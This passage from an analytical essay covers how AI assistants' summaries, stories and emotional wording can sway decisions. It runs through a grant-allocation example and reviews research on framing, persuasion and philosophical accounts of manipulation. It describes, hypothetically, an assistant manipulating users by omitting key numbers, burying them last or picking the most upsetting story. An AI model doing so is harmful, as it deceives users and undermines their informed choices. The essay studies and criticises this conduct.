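Both studies can be right because they set different tasks. The loan rules determine a correct answer and exclude the applicant's story from it. The donation task has no correct amount to give, and the model is instructed to behave like a person. A bank clerk could likewise reject a sympathetic loan applicant and still donate to a child's appeal without being inconsistent.

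Chun and Elkins warn that their result may not hold for open-ended questions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives the example of a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Adding a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the preference of some GPT-4 and Claude models.

The foundation officer's question could be "Which option is expected to save more lives for $100,000?" This has a definite answer, and the loan experiments suggest that hearing about Mateo's voice would not change the assistant's response. If the officer instead asks "How should we divide the money?", the assistant has to decide what matters, as in Raiyan's task. An officer who wants to maximise lives saved should therefore say so. However, neither study tested a model that had a vivid story and the number of lives each option would save,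 but no rule for choosing between the options.

### Choosing and writing are different tasks

The amount an assistant gives to victims is a poor guide to the summaries it will write for officers, because a summary depends on the source, the user's request and the style the model has learned for summaries. GPT-5.2 gave less to named children than to statistical victims, but it could still open a summary with Mateo because the newspaper article it was summarising did. Another model might give Rokia all its money and then leave her out of a summary as an inessential detail.

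*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles by 27 AI systems with summaries written by people. A summary counted as "framed" if it presented the story from a recognisable angle, for instance by stressing one aspect, using loaded words or assigning blame. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and an expert labelled 320 of the summaries to check the votes.

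The expert agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had passed as unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi use these rates to correct the totals. If p is the share of summaries that the models label as framed, then:

estimated framing rate = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

For example, if the models label 60% of a set as framed, the estimate is 53%, which is about the rate for human-written summaries of political news. The human rate for health and science was 31%. Larger systems, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, often exceeded the human rates in both areas. Many smaller systems fell below them, partly because their summaries were so poor that there was little to frame.

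The correction assumes that the voting models make the same errors on human summaries as on those from every AI system. The expert checked only AI summaries, so the comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between systems. Most of the systems are also well out of date.

The larger problem for the foundation is that "framed" covers too much. In one example, a person wrote that South African shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages, while a system described "a growing scandal" over meat products. This is framing, but it doesn't tell a victim's story. The family summary and the cost summary would probably both count as framed, since one stresses the Reyes family and the other the price of saving a life. A high framing rate therefore can't show that a system favours stories over numbers.

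More recent evidence suggests that AI summaries tend to lose stories and emotion. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of American political news from the Chrome, Edge and Comet browsers in early 2026. The summaries toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and added anger to only 2% of those that didn't. They were less personal than the original for about 73% of articles with a personal tone, and duller for 78% of the most engaging articles. Fear was a partial exception, as summaries reduced it in 21% of fearful articles but introduced it into 12% of the others. However, the automated fear labels matched human judgments only 74% of the time.

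Chrome's summaries come from Google's Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave every named child the full $5 in Raiyan's first experiment, yet Chrome's summaries were less personal than the original for 74% of articles with a personal tone. The comparison is loose because Chrome may use a different version of Gemini, but it fits the idea that a model can favour named people when it gives money and still make personal articles less personal when it summarises them.

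The browser study can't show how often summaries left out a victim like Mateo, because its measure of personal tone combines human-interest material with the journalist's own opinions. It also didn't measure whether summaries kept death tolls and other figures. A summary could leave out both the victims and the numbers, as in the flat account of the 312 villagers.

Newer models also have trouble identifying passages that might sway a reader. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, 50 news articles and asked them to mark passages that could trigger any of nine biases, including the identifiable victim effect. Even with ten worked examples, the models averaged only 0.09 at finding passages that could trigger that effect, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two trained annotators scored 0.55 against each other on a more lenient, word-by-word measure.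 The comparison between models and annotators is only rough, because only seven articles contained such a passage and the annotators had a detailed handbook while the models had one-line definitions.

The models scored at least four times higher when the task was only to detect whether an article contained such a passage. An officer who asks an assistant whether its draft relies too heavily on Mateo may therefore get the right answer without learning which sentences to change.

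## Do stories and emotional wording from an assistant change readers' judgments?

An assistant that dwells on Mateo, or reduces him to a statistic, does harm only if its wording changes what readers think or do. The charity experiments measured small gifts. Other studies have measured beliefs, attitudes and purchases, and some of these studies used text written by language models. Their results suggest that an assistant can fairly easily change readers' judgments by choosing which facts to emphasise. There is less evidence that emotional wording alone does so.

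### When a story persuades more than a statistic

Stories are more persuasive than statistics in some situations and less persuasive in others. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers on how well each persuades. Anecdotes were more persuasive when emotional engagement was high, as with a severe threat, a health issue or a problem that affects the reader personally. Statistics were more persuasive for milder threats, subjects other than health and problems that affect other people.

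This pattern gives no clear prediction for the foundation officer. Landslides and cholera are severe threats to life and health, which should make the anecdote more persuasive, but they threaten other people, which should make the statistic more persuasive. The prediction is clearer for a user who asks an assistant whether to have an operation, because the threat is severe, medical and personal. A story about one patient's bad experience could influence that user more than the complication rate. An assistant that adds such a story to seem warmer may therefore distort decisions most when users have the most at stake.

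A statistic could also persuade readers without making them more sensitive to scale. For example, a figure could convince the officer that the cholera programme works without making 50 lives seem worth much more than 2. Publication bias can also distort a pooled result, and it was serious in the research on named victims.

### What readers remember a day later

The officer may read a summary on Monday and decide on Thursday, so it matters how long the summary's influence lasts. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) studied this in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, using three imaginary products. Each product had received a number of reviews, and participants estimated the probability that a randomly chosen one was positive. The researchers told them that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so someone who knew nothing else should have answered 50%.

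For one product, participants read a statistic, such as "4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive." For another, they read a story that gave the verdict of a single review and typically described the reviewer's experience in six or seven sentences. In one story, Justin gets stale fish and has a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant. Participants learned nothing more about the third product. They answered immediately and again a day later, and accurate answers improved their chance of winning $30.

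Over that day, the effect of the statistics on people's answers shrank by an average of 73%, while the effect of the stories shrank by 33%. A story's effect on beliefs fades more slowly than a statistic's, a difference called the story-statistic gap.

An example shows how much this can matter. If we ignore the details of Justin's meal, one negative review and 4 positive reviews out of 13 justify about the same answer. The standard formula for this starting point is:

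chance of a positive review = (positive reviews seen + 1) / (reviews seen + 2)

That gives 1/3 for Justin's review and 5/15, also 1/3, for the statistic. If a reader answers 33% in both cases and then forgets at the average rates, a day later they would say about 39% for the restaurant Justin reviewed and 45% for the product with the statistic. Justin's single review would then have two and a half times as much influence as the 13 reviews in the statistic.

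Forgetting explains most of the gap. Participants failed to recall statistics in 73% of cases and stories in 39%. When they correctly remembered what kind of information they had seen and whether it was good or bad, the gap almost disappeared.

Graeber and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. People can easily confuse "4 of 13" with "7 of 11", but a story about a rude waiter is more distinctive. In line with this explanation, the gap widened as the researchers raised the number of products from one to three to six. Stories faded faster when they resembled one another, and a statistic lasted longer when participants had to imagine a typical review to go with it.

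An officer comparing six appeals may therefore confuse the six costs per life by the next day but still remember Mateo clearly. If every appeal featured a similar sick child, the officer might confuse the children too. But the participants had to rely on memory, so the gap might not matter for an officer who reopens the summary before deciding. The gap also persisted when the researchers changed how positive or negative the stories were, so it doesn't depend on sadness.

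### False stories after a correction

Suppose an assistant illustrates the cholera appeal with a moving account of a child, and the officer later learns that the child lived in a different district. The account is then no longer evidence about the programme. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) ran an experiment with much the same structure in *Learning From False Stories*.

They asked 1,500 people to estimate what percentage of analysts had rated each of four imaginary companies positively. Someone with no information should again have said 50%. Participants saw one analyst's verdict on each company. For two companies the verdict stood alone, and for the other two it came with a story, such as a paragraph praising the company's leaders. Participants then learned whether the verdict was about that company or an unrelated one, in which case they should have gone back to 50%.

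After an irrelevant verdict with no story, estimates remained an average of 1.3 percentage points from 50% in the direction of the verdict. With a story, they remained 4.2 points away. The story also made a difference when participants had to confirm that they had read the correction, and even when they knew before reading it that it was about another company. An effect of about 3 points is small, but the story should have had no effect.

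Musolff and colleagues misleadingly call the bare verdict a statistic, though it is one person's opinion. Their experiment measures what a story adds to a verdict. Unlike the experiment on memory, it doesn't compare a story with data about many cases.

To find out which part of the story mattered, Musolff and colleagues gave another 750 people neutral stories, which described where a company had its offices, what its products did and how it charged its clients, without praise or criticism. The added effect of the story fell to 0.87 points and was no longer statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.67 to 2.41, and its upper end equals the effect that the original stories had when participants read them as text. If the two kinds of story had the same effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 14% of the time. Neutral stories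 probably have a smaller effect, but the experiment was too small to establish that, or to support Musolff and colleagues' conclusion that neutral stories eliminate the effect.

The comparison doesn't isolate emotion either, because the neutral versions removed the original stories' reasons for the verdict along with their enthusiasm. One such reason was that the leaders put long-term value ahead of short-term gains. Few people would find a paragraph on competent management moving, but ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), an announcement from the economists' research cluster, describes the finding as one about emotional narratives.

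The stories did make the companies easier to imagine. In a further experiment, 1,000 people learned that the information about each company was irrelevant, then rated how vividly they could imagine the company. Ratings averaged 3.7 out of 7 after a story and 3.0 after a bare verdict. When participants described the company aloud, the emotion in their voices, as measured by software, followed the discarded story about twice as strongly as the discarded verdict. They were also slightly more confident in their estimates after a story, though those estimates were further from the right answer.

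Most of the effect came from people who admitted that the story had influenced them but still didn't fully correct for it. An officer who realises that the child came from the wrong district may have the same difficulty, so a correction at the end of a conversation is a poor substitute for checking the story first.

Zimmermann proposes answering false stories with emotional stories based on facts, but the experiments didn't test this. This approach might work against a false rumour, but a true story can still be unrepresentative, and its effect could be just as hard to undo.

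### Review summaries and the "32%" figure

People are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself, according to *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025). This is the published version of the paper on slanted summaries described earlier.

The 32% is a difference in percentage points. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summary and 52% after reading the original, according to *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the more exact figures of 83.7% and 52.3%, which is a relative increase of 60%. A 32% relative increase would have raised the rate from 52% to only 69%.

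Only 70 people took part. If 35 had read each version and given one answer each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 11 to 52 percentage points. Each person may have judged several products, which would change the interval, but the size of the effect would still be very uncertain. The academic who oversaw the peer review of Alessa and colleagues' paper called the experiment a pilot.

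A bigger problem is that people read summaries the researchers had chosen for drastically changing a review's message, for instance from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the paper, Alessa and colleagues found that only 1.4% to 2.2% of product-review summaries, depending on the model, turned a negative review into a positive one. Summaries more often made a positive review neutral, which would presumably put buyers off. Three of the four models made reviews more favourable about as often as less favourable. The fourth, Phi-3, made them less favourable more than twice as often as it made them more favourable.

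The experiment is reasonable evidence that a badly distorted summary can change what people say they would buy, but not that AI summaries generally increase sales. A summary that turns a complaint into praise is also closer to a false statement than to the officer's family summary, which is accurate but selective.

### Search summaries that select from the facts

A much larger experiment comes closer to that case. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a page of mock search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. On each page, four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. About four-fifths of participants also saw a 100-word summary that added no facts to the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, with instructions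 to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

Participants then answered on six-point scales. Compared with people who saw no summary, their answers moved towards the summary's position by these amounts:

| Measure | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Views on policy | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

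Attitudes shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. People who read about benefits and people who read about harms therefore differed by about half a standard deviation, although both groups saw the same twelve results.

Xu and colleagues directly compared how strongly the warning and reassuring summaries affected readers, and found no significant difference on any of the three measures. So the data don't establish that warnings affect intentions and policy views more than reassurance does, even though the table may give that impression.

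A harm summary changed attitudes 0.26 points more at the top of the page than in the middle. The corresponding difference for benefit summaries was not significant, and position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. Benefit summaries had more influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the subject. People who generally trusted AI were also easier to influence on several measures. An officer who has never funded a cholera programme, and who uses an assistant because it has been reliable before, may find it hard to resist a summary's influence.

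These findings suggest that attaching the two full appeals to the family summary might not undo its slant. Xu and colleagues' participants could read the opposing evidence on the same page, and spent about as long there as people without a summary. But they could not open the search results, as real searchers can, and someone responsible for $100,000 has more reason to read on. Xu and colleagues also measured attitudes immediately, so their experiment can't show whether the effects would last until Thursday.

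Participants trusted the benefit and harm summaries about equally, although each left out one side of the evidence.

### Emotional wording in rewritten news

Xu and colleagues varied which facts a summary emphasised but didn't set out to vary its tone. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested tone in *When AI Rewrites the News*. They had language models rewrite a news article about emergency managers preparing for disasters without counting on FEMA, the US federal disaster agency. The four rewritten versions used either neutral or highly emotional language, and gave either one point of view or several. Each version had 45 American readers, and another 45 people read the original.

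The rewriting affected how people felt, especially when the language was emotional. On a five-point scale, average disgust rose from 2.62 after the original to as much as 3.36 after a rewritten version. Anxiety rose from 2.84 to as much as 3.53, and anger from 2.93 to 3.51.

Readers' opinions of the article hardly differed between versions. Before they learned that AI had rewritten it, readers of the two emotional versions rated its trustworthiness at 5.44 and 5.42 out of 7, compared with 5.27 and 5.20 for the neutral versions and 5.38 for the original. These differences were not significant. Khatiwada and colleagues write in their abstract that extreme sentiment lowered trustworthiness, but before the AI rewriting was disclosed, readers trusted the emotional versions slightly more, if anything.

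The abstract is also unreliable on disclosure. Trust fell by about 0.26 points after readers learned about the AI, but the abstract says disclosure modestly improved it. Readers had also seen the original article by then, so comparing the two may explain part of the drop.

Some participants may not have answered carefully. They rated every version about 5 out of 7 for both bias and trustworthiness, which is an odd combination. If some were clicking through without much thought, the study could have missed real effects. It also used only one article, and the emotional versions tended to keep or add quotations and personal descriptions of harm. The stronger feelings may have come from that material as much as from the adjectives.

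Still, the pattern is worrying for developers because readers became more upset without becoming noticeably more suspicious. Trust ratings may therefore be no more useful for detecting emotional text than they were for detecting persuasive text in Kerr and colleagues' study of nuclear power.

We also can't infer from readers' stronger feelings that they would have made different decisions. Khatiwada and colleagues didn't ask how much the government should spend on disasters. In the charity experiments, vivid material sometimes made people more emotional without making them more generous.

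Emotional wording might instead affect decisions by making bad arguments harder to recognise. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2026), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, used language models to add emotional appeals to fallacious arguments while keeping the faulty logic the same. People's F1 score for detecting the fallacies, which combines the share of fallacies they caught with the share of their reports that were correct, fell by an average of 14.5%. They did worse when they felt fear or sadness than when they felt enjoyment.

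An officer who is upset about Mateo could similarly overlook the gap in an argument that the rescue is bound to succeed because Mateo is still calling for help. His calls are little evidence that anyone can reach him in time.

### When dense information persuades more than a story

The main evidence that stories are not the chief concern comes from research on political persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with people and collected 76,977 responses. Models were more persuasive when they filled the conversation with information than when they told stories.

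The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This may be because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of true ones, so the finding doesn't show that people find falsehoods more convincing. Someone given dozens of figures in a short conversation is unlikely to check them all.

Musolff and colleagues' participants could largely disregard a bare verdict, but only because the researchers told them plainly that it was irrelevant. When a chatbot's argument contains many figures, nobody tells readers which ones to disregard, so the result offers little reassurance here.

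A writer can also mislead with figures that are all correct. Suppose that about 100 people in the cholera district would die without the programme, and that the assistant sends the officer this:

> The cholera programme will reach 40,000 people in 112 villages. It will deliver 1.3 million water-purification tablets, train 260 health workers, raise access to safe water from 41% to 93% and halve cholera deaths. The landslide rescue will help 2 people.

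This summary distorts the choice badly, even though it mentions no child and has hardly an emotional word. It puts the 40,000 people the programme will reach beside the 2 the rescue will save. An officer who compared those numbers would think the programme did 20,000 times as much good, when it saves 25 times as many lives. The tablets and health workers make the programme sound substantial, but the officer can't work out from them how many people will live. "Halve cholera deaths" doesn't give the number either, since it would be just as true if the programme reduced deaths from 2 to 1.

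The distortion happens to favour the option that saves more lives, but the same technique would also favour a programme that reached 40,000 people and saved nobody. An assistant's developers would miss the distortion if they watched only for sad stories or only required more numbers.

Hackenburg and colleagues' finding is a limited guide to summaries, because their models were trying to persuade people in conversation, on political questions where many people want reasons. A story that a chatbot tells in support of a policy may also move people less than a news report about a real boy under rubble. Freling and colleagues' results suggest that stories may still persuade better than facts in an appeal about a landslide, even if facts persuade better in an argument about taxes. But stories were not the most persuasive tool in Hackenburg and colleagues' large experiments, which is evidence against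 assuming that they always are for an assistant.

### Emotional wording and the number of victims

None of these experiments varied both an assistant's emotional wording and the number of victims, so they offer only indirect evidence on parts of the officer's problem. Xu and colleagues' results are the best guide to the effect of an assistant giving one side of the evidence, and this one-sidedness accounts for much of the difference between the family and cost summaries. Khatiwada and colleagues' results make it plausible that emotional wording would upset the officer without arousing suspicion. Neither study can show whether making readers angry or anxious would change how much they care about the difference between 2 deaths and 50.

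Measuring support for a single programme wouldn't answer that question, because vivid wording could make people more generous at every scale without changing their sensitivity to scale. It could also make them overlook the number, as its critics fear, or help them grasp what the number means, as Slovic hopes.

A researcher could tell these possibilities apart with four groups of readers. Each group would read an assistant's summary of one cholera programme and name the largest grant it deserved. The programme would save either 5 lives or 50, and the wording would be either plain or vivid. The vivid version would describe the same patient in both cases, and all four would state the number of lives with equal prominence. These invented results illustrate what might happen:

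| Wording and its effect | Typical grant for 5 lives | Typical grant for 50 lives | Scale elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $50,000 | $200,000 | 0.60 |
| Vivid, raising all grants equally | $100,000 | $400,000 | 0.60 |
| Vivid, drowning out the number | $150,000 | $225,000 | 0.18 |
| Vivid, giving the number meaning | $50,000 | $400,000 | 0.90 |

In all three vivid cases, readers offer more for 50 lives than they do after the plain version. A researcher who tested only the 50-life programme would therefore see vivid wording raise offers each time, but could not tell whether readers' sense of scale had been weakened, strengthened or left unchanged.

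The experiment should set no upper limit on grants, unlike the charity studies, which had a $5 limit. Readers who would give nothing would need a separate analysis, since zero has no logarithm. If the logarithms of the other grants had a standard deviation of 1, about 590 usable answers would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 in elasticity four times out of five. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 2,400, slightly more than the number of people in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

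Testing the officer's own choice requires one more comparison, because Mateo's story belongs to a rival appeal. Researchers could run the test proposed earlier, in which only some readers see his story, and also vary how many lives the cholera programme saves. If reading about one trapped boy dulls concern for larger numbers, grants to the cholera programme should rise less between 5 lives and 50 among people who read his story than among those who didn't.

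## When vivid writing becomes manipulation

An experiment could show that Mateo's story changes how the officer divides the money, but not whether the assistant wronged the officer by telling it. Manipulation is influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong.

Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between giving people reasons and forcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could nag her, make her feel guilty, or put her in an emotional state that makes his plan seem more appropriate than it is. The family summary might have an effect like the last of these.

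### Four accounts of manipulation

The simplest account is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, which explains why it seems to be the opposite of rational persuasion. If a subliminal message could make people drink Coke without thinking about it, that would surely be manipulation. But if "bypassing" means that the person doesn't think at all, almost nothing qualifies, since someone can think hard about her plans while another person is making her feel guilty. If it means influencing someone by anything other than reasons, the definition is too broad. Gruesome pictures can put people off smoking without giving them new information, and a candidate can impress an employer by dressing up for an interview, though this is little evidence of what they're like on an ordinary working day. Few people would call either of these manipulation. We could count some appeals to emotion as reasons,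 but then we would have to decide which ones, which is the question we wanted the account to answer.

Robert Noggle gave a more specific account in 1996. He argues that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those standards. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short when someone focuses too much on something that matters less to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago fits this account well because he gives Othello false beliefs and unjustified jealousy.

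Nagging doesn't fit this account well, because a parent who gives in to nagging and buys a teenager a phone may have no false belief and no misplaced emotion. Noggle has since proposed that people who give in to pressure make a different mistake, which is to act against their own better judgment. It isn't clear that they always do, since buying the phone may be a sensible way to get some peace.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that the person being influenced isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Their account explains why manipulation threatens people's control over their own choices, since nobody can examine an influence they haven't noticed. It also covers framing effects, as when a surgeon gets a patient to agree to an operation by mentioning the 90% who survive and not the 10% who die. Guilt trips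 are a counterexample, because the victim almost always notices them. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions and not the influence itself, but the intention can be obvious too, as when a teenager nags.

Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are guilty of a kind of negligence. On his account, they try to influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. A salesman who doesn't care whether his pitch contains a good argument, so long as it sells, is manipulative in this sense. But the account may be too broad. A father who sings to calm a frightened child chooses the song because it works, without asking whether it gives her a reason to be calm, and most of us wouldn't call him a manipulator. Shlomo Cohen might, but he applies the word to many harmless ways of putting people at ease and denies that manipulation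 is typically bad.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Noggle's definition requires an attempt to make someone's mental states worse, so unintended effects don't count. Klenk's definition requires less, because an influencer can be negligent without wanting to mislead anyone. The hidden-influence definition, as worded above, depends only on what the affected person can notice. Philosophers who think manipulation undermines reason differ in their views, but Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo both include intention in their definitions.

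These differences matter for AI assistants because people dispute whether assistants have intentions. Suppose a developer trains an assistant partly on readers' ratings, and readers prefer summaries that open with a suffering child. The assistant may learn to open with one every time, although nobody at the company chose this and nobody can tell what, if anything, the assistant intends. On Noggle's account, the officer may have no manipulator to complain about. On Klenk's, the officer could complain about the developer, who rewarded whatever readers liked without checking whether it gave them relevant information. Klenk (2022) also argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that technology can manipulate people even if it has no intentions.

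Some standards for honest persuasion are even harder to apply to an assistant. One of the political theorist Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for democratic debate forbids appeals to emotions the persuader doesn't share. If an assistant has no emotions, it would break this condition whenever it described Mateo movingly, whatever else it told the officer. A developer could hardly adopt the condition without deciding whether the assistant feels anything.

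But developers can test an assistant's habits without knowing its intentions. They could give it the records of ten cholera patients, ask for a summary that includes one patient's story, and repeat this with 50 different sets of records. An assistant that chose at random would pick the most upsetting record about 5 times. If the assistant being tested picked it 40 times, officers would usually be getting the most upsetting story, whether or not the assistant intended that. The developers would still have to check whether those records were also the most informative.

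### Five versions of the summary

The accounts are easier to compare on particular texts. Suppose the cholera programme's records include a boy called Luis, whose illness was much like that of most other patients. The assistant could write this:

> For $100,000, the cholera programme should save 50 lives and the landslide rescue should save 2. Ana Reyes and her six-year-old son, Mateo, have been under the rubble of their home since Tuesday night. Rescuers can hear Mateo calling. Luis, who is seven, caught cholera last month. By evening he could not stand, but he went home after three days of treatment.

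The assistant could also depart from this text in four ways:

- **Numbers last:** It moves the first sentence to the end.
- **No numbers:** It drops the first sentence.
- **Most upsetting story:** It keeps the numbers first but replaces Luis with Rosa, who is nine and spent a night beside the bodies of her parents after cholera killed them both. Rosa's story is true. The assistant picks it because it is the most upsetting one in the records.
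- **Requested appeal:** The officer reads the original text, then asks for the most moving case for the rescue. The assistant writes only about Ana and Mateo.

The table applies each account to the five versions. An entry of "yes" means that the version counts as manipulation.

| Version | Bypasses reason | Induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion | Hidden influence | Negligent about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
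| Typical story, full numbers | Only on the loose reading | No | No | No |
| Numbers last | Only on the loose reading | Only if the assistant means to distract | Arguably | Only if the assistant ignores how the order affects understanding |
| No numbers | Only on the loose reading | Yes, if deliberate | Yes | Yes |
| Most upsetting story | Only on the loose reading | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Requested appeal | Only on the loose reading | No | No | Arguably |

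The idea of bypassing reason doesn't help distinguish these five texts. None of them is manipulation on the strict reading, because an officer can keep thinking while reading any of them, but all of them are on the loose reading, because each includes details that could move the officer by something other than reasons.

The other three accounts agree about the version with no numbers, if the assistant had the numbers and left them out. The officer reads about one boy on each side, so the choice looks even. He or she can't tell from the text that one option would save 25 times as many people.

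They differ on the version with the numbers last. The officer can see the figures, but may not notice that reading them after the two boys' stories makes them seem less important. Position did matter for some of the summaries in the search experiment. A developer might reply that something has to come last. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards a better option, similarly point out that cafeterias have to put some food at eye level.

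The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, an assistant has to put something last, but that doesn't excuse putting the 50 lives there so that the officer will have stopped paying attention before reaching them.

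The accounts also disagree about using the most upsetting story. Suppose the assistant adds that Rosa's case was the worst in the records. The officer now knows how the assistant chose the story and won't mistake Rosa for a typical patient, which removes most of the objection on Noggle's account and the hidden-influence account. The problem remains on Klenk's account, because the assistant still picked the story for its effect. Klenk's view seems too strict here, because an officer who knows that Rosa's case is exceptional and has read the full figures has little reason to complain.

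Rosa's story also pushes the officer towards the option that saves more lives, which raises the question of whether a good result can excuse manipulation. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. If Tonya were a terrorist who had hidden a bomb, and Irving an interrogator who played on her feelings to find it, most people would excuse him. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but preventing a great harm can outweigh it when no better means is available. The assistant has a better means, since it can state that one grant would save 50 people and the other 2. An officer who knows this and still prefers the rescue may be acting on a view like Frick's, and using Rosa's story to override that view would be harder to excuse.

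The requested appeal looks innocent on most accounts of manipulation, because the officer already has the figures and asked for a one-sided text. Theatregoers also want someone to play on their emotions. It would be different if the rescue charity ordered the same appeal and sent it to the officer, because the charity's request doesn't show that the officer agreed to anything. The influence would still be fairly open, since the officer would recognise a fundraising letter and discount it, but the officer might never learn about the 50 lives.

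### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies can write rules without first choosing a definition of manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it often matters more to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it really is a problem. The five versions include some candidates, such as leaving out a decisive number or hiding how the assistant picked a story.

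*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It generally favors "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", but it does tell Claude not to manipulate people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is "accurate and relevant". It also treats creating a false impression through selective framing as deception. It doesn't consider writing a persuasive piece at a user's request dishonest, since Claude isn't presenting the piece as its own opinion.

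The version with no numbers would break these rules because the boys' stories, though each is accurate and relevant, together give a false impression of the choice. The most upsetting story probably breaks them too, because without a warning Rosa's case gives a false picture of the usual patient. The typical story and the requested appeal follow the rules. The version with the numbers last is hard to classify, since everything in it is accurate and relevant. Whether the order exploits a weakness may depend on why Claude chose it, so the dispute about intentions matters here too.

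Askell and colleagues give Claude a second reason to mention the cholera figures. They want it to consider users' ultimate goals. In their example, a programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug would also want to hear about the others. An officer who asks only about the rescue presumably wants to spend the grant well, and would want to hear that it could save 50 people elsewhere. Askell and colleagues also say that if Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it can voice its concerns but should then do as the user wishes. By analogy, Claude could write the requested appeal and remind the officer of the cholera programme, but shouldn't refuse the request or deliberately write a weak appeal.

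OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The default most relevant to the officer is objectivity. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can explicitly ask a GPT model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want this from a guess about what they would like to hear.

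The Spec therefore permits the requested appeal. It wouldn't permit GPT to guess that the officer is especially sympathetic to children and open with Rosa for that reason. The objective default should also rule out the version with no numbers, but it doesn't specify where the numbers belong in a summary.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a commitment not to let anyone use the company's models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. It also told the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the company's basic commitments, its "red line principles", did not change in October 2026. The one on manipulation mainly limits what people may do with the models. It would cover a campaign that sent thousands of officers appeals tailored to their fears. It fits less well when an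 assistant gives thousands of officers the same slant without anyone planning it, although the effect on grants could be just as large.

The new Spec does address users who might choose differently on reflection. Mowshowitz quotes a passage telling GPT to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think more carefully. But GPT shouldn't treat its guess about what users would decide as a decision they have already made. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October versions, describes one of the examples. A user who once asked GPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. GPT should ask whether the user intends an exception, rather than placing the order straight away or refusing it.

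The same approach could help if an officer said last month that the foundation aimed to save as many lives as possible, but now asks for the most moving case for the rescue. GPT could ask whether the rescue is meant to be an exception. That would bring up the 50 lives without GPT deciding that the officer "really" wants to fund the cholera programme.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The order of a summary is a difficult case because nothing in the text is false or missing. Both companies also admit their models can fall short of these documents. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this for Claude, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. So even a rule that clearly forbids leaving out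 the numbers doesn't guarantee that the officer will get them.

### The European prohibition

The European Union's AI Act has a legally binding but much narrower rule against manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to other people.

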